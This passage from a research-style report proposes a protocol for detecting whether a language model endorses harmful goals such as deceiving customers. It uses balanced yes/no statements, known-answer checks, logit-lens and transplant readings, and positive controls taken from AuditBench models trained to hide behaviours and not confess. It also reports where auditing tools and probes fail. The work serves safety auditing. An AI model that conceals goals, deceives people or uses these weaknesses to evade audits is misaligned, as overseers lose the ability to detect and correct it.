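A direction found from meaningful content can have side effects too. When Wu and Shi pushed Gemma towards attributing intent to harm, its ratings of self-interest rose from 0.89 points below the human average to 0.06 below, but its ratings of concern for others, already 0.53 points above the average, rose to 0.78 above. When they pushed its ratings of duty down, the ratings changed little until the push reached about 80% of the difference between the two sets of texts, and then fell steeply, so an experiment at only one strength could have found almost no effect or a very large one.

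A more convincing experiment would start with a model that sometimes deceives people in ordinary tasks and weaken its early "yes" by no more than the signal normally varies. If the model then deceived people less often, without becoming worse at the tasks in general, that would be evidence that the signal affects its behaviour.

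## A control design for early-layer readings of harmful goals

Most of the methods needed to test an early "yes" about a model's own harmful goals already exist, but researchers have used them separately and mostly on other topics. The protocol proposed here combines them and has not been tested as a whole.

| Part of the protocol | Where researchers have tried it | What remains untried |
|---|---|---|
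| Reversed questions in several answer formats | Huang, on final answers to moral dilemmas | Intermediate layers and the model's own goals |
| Using only layers that pass known-answer checks | Wu and Shi, with probes for another person's motives | The yes-no margin |
| A second lens and transplanted states | Deng, on pairs of short contexts | Questions about goals |
| Models with a trained-in goal as positive controls | Hollinsworth and colleagues, with a probe that reads six layers together | Reading one layer at a time |

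### The questions

Each item is one specific goal. "Deceiving people" is too broad, because a model could reasonably approve of surprise parties and bluffing at cards. A study of deception could instead use 60 narrower goals, such as misleading customers about refunds, inventing sources or hiding a mistake from a supervisor. Each goal appears in four statements, and the model answers whether each one is true of it:

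| Statement | Key |
|---|---|
| I want to mislead customers about refunds | +1 |
| I want to be honest with customers about refunds | −1 |
| I don't want to be honest with customers about refunds | +1 |
| I don't want to mislead customers about refunds | −1 |

The key is +1 if "yes" expresses the harmful goal and −1 if "no" does. Statements work better than direct questions because "no" is an ambiguous reply to a question like "Don't you want to be honest?"

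Reversing a statement with an opposite word has a different weakness from reversing it with "not". "Honest" is a pleasant word and "mislead" is unpleasant, and a layer might favour "yes" after pleasant words whatever the statement means. Suppose this association adds $v$ to the margin after "honest" and subtracts $v$ after "mislead". Half the difference between the first two statements is then $s - v$, so the layer seems more opposed to misleading customers than it is. "I want to mislead" and "I don't want to mislead" share a verb, so $v$ cancels, but this pair is useful only once the layer has combined "not" with the verb. From then on, multiplying each of the four margins by its key and averaging the results gives $s$ without $v$.

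Each item also needs three control versions. The first replaces the harmful goal with a harmless one that the model denies about as firmly in its final answer. If the final margins differ, ordinary processing can look like suppression. The second is a question about a character whose description determines the answer. The third uses a made-up verb, as in "I want to florp customers about refunds". This is still a proposal, unlike an empty input such as "N/A", but it gives the model almost nothing to approve or reject.

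Superficial differences between prompts can confound a comparison. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the prompts in one benchmark began with either "Answer" or "Make". That word alone predicted, with an AUC of 0.973, whether the model would output the marker the methods were meant to predict. Before reading any layer, researchers should check that length, first words and the number of negations don't predict the key.

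### Answer formats and the layer-wise equation

The yes-no format needs both printed orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". The neutral format uses the letters A and B, with both meanings and both orders, as in Huang's crossed battery. That makes six formats, so four statements produce 24 prompts for each version of an item. With 60 items, each in its original and three control versions, the study needs 5,760 prompts. Each prompt takes one pass through the model, with no need to generate text.

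For each prompt $i$ and layer $\ell$, let $m_i$ be the score of the affirmative answer minus the score of the negative one. In the neutral format, the affirmative answer is whichever letter means "yes". The proposed model is

$$m_i^{(\ell)} = f_i\,w^{(\ell)} + o_i\,r^{(\ell)} + g_i\,b^{(\ell)} + a^{(\ell)} + k_i\,s^{(\ell)} + e_i^{(\ell)}.$$

| Term | Meaning | Code |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | Word default | $f_i$ is 1 with "yes" and "no", 0 with letters |
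| $r$ | Preference for the answer printed first | $o_i$ is +1 if the affirmative answer comes first, −1 otherwise |
| $b$ | Preference for the letter A | $g_i$ is +1 if A means "yes", −1 if B does, 0 without letters |
| $a$ | Verdict attachment | None, since it affects every prompt |
| $s$ | Stance in favour of the goal | $k_i$ is the key |
| $e$ | Remaining error, including lens error | None |

Because the design is balanced, simple averages separate the terms. The average margin in the letter format is $a$, and the average in the yes-no format is $w + a$. Multiplying each margin by its key before averaging gives $s$.

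The letters also keep the lens's fixed errors from affecting verdict attachment or stance. In the equation, the lens's fixed margin between "yes" and "no" is part of $w$. Its fixed margin between A and B changes sign when the letters swap meanings, so it becomes part of $b$. Lens errors that differ between statements can still affect both verdict attachment and stance.

Deng's results suggest that the model may connect an answer to its letter only at a later layer, so researchers should estimate the stance separately in the two formats.

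Researchers should also report the combined probability of the two answers. Wu and Shi had models rate statements from 1 to 6, and excluded any rating for which the six digits together had a probability below 20%. The same rule would work for final answers, but it might exclude nearly all readings from intermediate layers if their probabilities are as close to zero as those in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. At those layers, it would be better to accept a low-probability reading only if a transplant test confirms it.

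### The known-answer check

A layer's reading on harmful goals is useful only if the same lens, layer and answer format give the right result on questions with known answers. These control questions should include factual opposites, such as "The Nile is longer than the Thames" and "The Nile is shorter than the Thames", and factual statements with and without "not". They should also ask about characters whose goals the prompt states. If the character is a swindler, the right answer is "yes" when the question is whether he wants to mislead customers and "no" when it is whether he wants to be honest with them. For a scrupulous clerk, the answers are reversed. A layer that favours "yes" after pleasant words would give the right answers for the clerk but not for the swindler.

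The check should score the difference in margin between paired statements, not each margin alone. Llama-3.1-8B got only about half of Zhou and colleagues' negated prompts right, but adding "not" moved the margin in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs. Scoring single answers would have suggested that the model barely responds to negation.

Wu and Shi's rules for choosing layers are the closest precedent. They examined every third layer of the 48-layer Gemma 4 12B, starting at layer 6. They used a layer for a given motive only if its probe detected that motive in stories about unfamiliar events with an AUC of at least 0.8, and if adding the irrelevant detail that the doctor acted "on a Tuesday afternoon" changed the reading by less than 0.2 on the probe's scale. For intent to harm, a sentence denying the motive also had to score below 0.5.

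Only layers 27 to 45 qualified for intent to harm and self-interest. The earliest layer to qualify for any motive was layer 15, for duty. A similar check on the yes-no margin might exclude most of the first third of a model. That would be useful, because it would show that "yes" signals in those layers can't support conclusions about goals.

A reasonable rule for the yes-no margin is that the difference must have the right sign in at least 80% of settled pairs. Each layer should meet this rule separately for opposites, for "not" and for letters. Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit negation, so their results don't show when a model distinguishes opposites such as "mislead" and "be honest with".

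Without this check, a calculated stance of zero is easy to misread. Suppose a layer has a default of +1 and a stance of +2 in favour of misleading customers, but its state doesn't yet reflect the "not". The margin is then +3 on both "I want to mislead customers" and "I don't want to mislead customers". Half the difference gives a stance of zero and half the sum gives a default of +3, so the stance has been counted as part of the default. A layer with no stance and a default of +3 would give the same numbers.

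A zero stance from "not" pairs therefore tells us nothing about a model's attitude until the negated meaning reaches the answer position, at about layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Pairs of opposites avoid this problem, but a zero from them is just as uninformative at layers that don't yet distinguish the two opposites.

### An invented example

Two imaginary 40-layer models give the following average margins in the yes-no format. "In favour" means statements with a key of +1, and "against" means those with a key of −1. The default is half the sum of the margins, so it combines the word default, verdict attachment and the lens's fixed error.

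| Model and layer | In favour | Against | Default | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, layer 10 | +2.1 | +1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Model A, layer 30 | −1.0 | +2.4 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| Model B, layer 10 | +2.1 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

A researcher who used only statements in favour of the goal would find the same margin, +2.1, at layer 10 of both models. The reversed statements show that nearly all of this margin comes from a default towards "yes" in Model A, while most of it comes from the model's stance on the goal in Model B.

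The known-answer check shows how far to trust these numbers. Suppose the difference in Model A has the right sign in 54% of settled pairs at layer 10 and 95% at layer 30. The stance of −1.7 at layer 30 then counts as evidence that the model opposes the goal by then. The stance of 0.1 at layer 10 doesn't show that the model was neutral there, because the difference at that layer barely separates true statements from false ones.

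If Model B's layer 10 also fails the check, its stance of 1.5 is no more reliable. The two kinds of statement differ at that layer, but the difference could come from the tone of the words. If the layer passes, Model B becomes a candidate for suppressed endorsement, and the researcher has to compare it with the controls.

The letters would split Model A's default further. If the average margin at layer 10 is +0.4 with letters, then 0.4 of the default is verdict attachment and the other 1.6 comes from the word "yes" or the lens. This split is valid only if layer 10 also passes the check with letters.

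### A second lens and a transplant test

The logit lens can make different errors on a statement and its reversal, as it did in Deng's work on Llama. A tuned lens trained on general text, or the Jacobian lens, could provide a second reading. A stance counts only if both lenses give it the same sign. But both lenses decode the same vector, so they could make the same mistake.

A transplant avoids decoding the intermediate layer. The researcher copies the vector just before the answer into the same layer of a run on a neutral prompt, such as "Answer yes or no", and then runs the remaining layers. The researcher repeats this for all four statements and averages the four final margins with their keys as before. A positive average means later layers can turn the difference into an answer that favours the goal.

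The transplant needs its own check on statements with known answers. If vectors from "The Nile is longer than the Thames" don't raise the final margin more than vectors from the reversed statement, a null result on harmful goals is meaningless. The check will probably fail at early layers, where much of the statement's meaning has not yet reached the answer position.

Researchers should also compare each layer with the model's final output, which is easier to read. In the hidden-goal tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the final yes-no margin on the follow-up question separated lies from honest denials with a median AUC of 91.3% across the eight models, compared with 90.8% for their most elaborate probe. If an intermediate layer doesn't separate them better than the final margin, it adds little to an audit, though it may still help explain how the model reaches its answer.

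### Models that have the goal

Finding no harmful stance in an ordinary model proves little unless the same protocol finds one in a model known to have a harmful goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that could serve as positive controls. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including inventing citations, promoting itself and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers taught the behaviours through example conversations or documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess.

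Researchers need to confirm that a model shows the behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of the original Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the confidence interval. Seven of the 13 models passed.

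A model's behaviour is also not enough to make it a good positive control, because its goal may become detectable only after the conversation contains an example of that behaviour, as with Hollinsworth and colleagues' maths model. Positive controls should therefore include questions that follow such an example.

They should also cover both training methods. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent tools for discovering the hidden behaviours. With its best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviours from documents, with weaker training against confession. The advantage of such tools largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations, with stronger training against confession. A protocol tested only on the easier models could therefore look much more sensitive than it is.

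The logit lens gave the agent little benefit on any type of model. This is discouraging, but the agent's task was harder than testing for one suspected goal with balanced questions. The tool decoded layer 50 of 80 on 50 generic prompts, and the agent had to work out the behaviour from the resulting words.

The protocol may well fail on its positive controls. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* concludes that none of its methods reliably recovered a state that the model had been trained to signal. The best linear probe reached a median AUC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks, and the best activation-oracle reading reached 0.632. If the protocol performs this poorly on its positive controls, a negative result can't show that another model doesn't endorse harmful goals.

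### Shuffled keys and dead salmon

Negative controls test whether the analysis finds a stance where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model. Even with random weights, some of BERT's activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive.

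The simplest negative control for this protocol is to shuffle the keys, which requires no new runs of the model. The researcher randomly chooses about half the items, reverses all their keys and recalculates the average stance. Repeating this many times shows how large a stance can arise by chance. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 shuffles are enough to reach 0.05 but not a stricter threshold.

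Shuffling won't reveal an error that consistently follows the real key, such as a reaction to unpleasant words, but the four-statement design and the swindler questions address this. As another control, the original model without the trained-in goal should not show the stance found in the positive control. Researchers can also rotate the activations randomly before decoding them. This preserves the distances between the vectors but destroys their relation to the vocabulary, so a stance of the same size after rotation would be suspicious.

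### Counting the evidence

The 24 prompts about one goal share its subject and wording, so they aren't 24 independent pieces of evidence. Rerunning a prompt adds nothing because it gives the same scores. The number of items therefore matters much more than the number of prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which reduces 195 rows of data to 75 units.

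Wu and Shi's results show how much the choice of unit matters. When they treated simulated respondents as the unit, their uncertainty was only ±0.01 to ±0.02. They instead used the 70 events in their probe's training stories as the unit. For self-interest, this gave a difference of −0.05 between the model's rating and its internal reading, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.13, roughly ten times as wide.

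A formula called the design effect describes the loss of information. If each item has $\bar n$ readings with a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1).$$

With 24 readings per item and a correlation of 0.5 between readings of the same item, the design effect is 12.5, so the 1,440 readings from 60 items carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that account for such grouping. With only 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate can have a rate of 8% to 12%.

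The easiest solution is to calculate one stance per item and average those. If the stances have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over 60 items has a standard error of 0.19. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which allow for correlated readings without reducing each item to one number. To fit the whole equation at once, researchers can adapt the template in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), which gives each item its own baseline, but they would need to let the stance vary between items too.

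Testing every layer creates the multiple-comparisons problem shown by the dead-salmon fMRI study. At a 5% threshold, a 40-layer model with no stance anywhere would produce two false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 here. Reaching that threshold requires about 800 shuffles of the keys. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. *Before the Word* (2026), which studies how small models represent names, applies it across all combinations of layer and model.

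Alternatively, researchers can choose one number in advance, such as the average stance over all early layers that pass the known-answer check. *Excess Separability* (2026), a method for detecting whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, does this and so avoids correcting across layers.

Choosing the best reading after seeing the results can make almost any method look informative. In the evaluation-awareness study, the best oracle reading had a median AUC of 0.632. The same reading from the base model, without the oracle's training, scored 0.362. But the base model's own best reading out of 18 scored 0.580, which removed most of the oracle's apparent advantage.

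A non-significant result is not enough to show that a model has no harmful stance, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Researchers should decide in advance how large a stance would matter, using the positive controls as a guide, and check whether they can exclude a stance of that size. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and a layer that passes the known-answer check gives a stance of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.19. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.42, so the result excludes a stance of 0.5 or more.

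Before collecting data, researchers should fix the items, layers, thresholds and interpretation of each result. *Before the Word* recorded digital fingerprints of its plan and materials, so that any later change could be detected, and reported two deviations. Fixing the comparisons in advance also prevents selective reporting. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe had to beat four baselines. It beat only one, which scored zero, and its accuracy of 2.0% was below the 2.8% expected by chance. Reporting only the comparison it won would have made this failure look like a positive finding.

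### What each result would mean

Every row of the table applies to cases where the model rejects the harmful goal in its final answer. Every row except the first also requires that the layer passes the known-answer check and that the protocol detects the goal in the positive controls.

| Result at the layer | View it supports | Cost if that view is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the known-answer check, or the positive controls fail | Cannot tell | Further tests delay the release of a safe model |
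| The lenses disagree, and the transplant shows no stance although it works on settled pairs | Reading artefact | Researchers dismiss a goal that acts by another route |
| "Yes" for both keys, but not with letters | Word default, or a fixed lens error if the transplant doesn't reproduce it | Researchers overlook a pull towards affirming proposals |
| "Yes" for both keys, with letters too | Acceptance before evaluation | Researchers mistake an effect of the labels for a general tendency |
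| Stance against the goal | Rejection by that layer | Researchers miss a goal that appears only in other circumstances |
| Stance in favour, but no larger than on the harmless or third-person controls | A general or topic-related effect, not endorsement | Researchers miss a goal that the controls happen to share |
| Stance in favour, above every control, with both lenses and the transplant agreeing | Possible suppressed endorsement, which still needs a behavioural test | Developers retrain or withhold a harmless model |

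Results can combine these patterns. A layer might have a large word default and a small stance in favour of the goal, so researchers should report every term of the equation instead of choosing one row.

A false alarm can cause delay, and it can also lead developers to train the model until the inner "yes" disappears. That training may remove the signal without changing what the model does, and the protocol would then no longer work on that model. A miss could lead people to deploy a model with a harmful goal and be less careful with it because it passed the test. Treating a result of "cannot tell" as "no goal" carries the same risk.

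The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have a harmful goal. A strict threshold catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. A looser one catches 18 and wrongly flags 147. The looser threshold catches two more models but adds 98 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be a reasonable assumption for a first screen followed by behavioural tests. It would be harder to defend if developers retrained a model because of a positive result alone.
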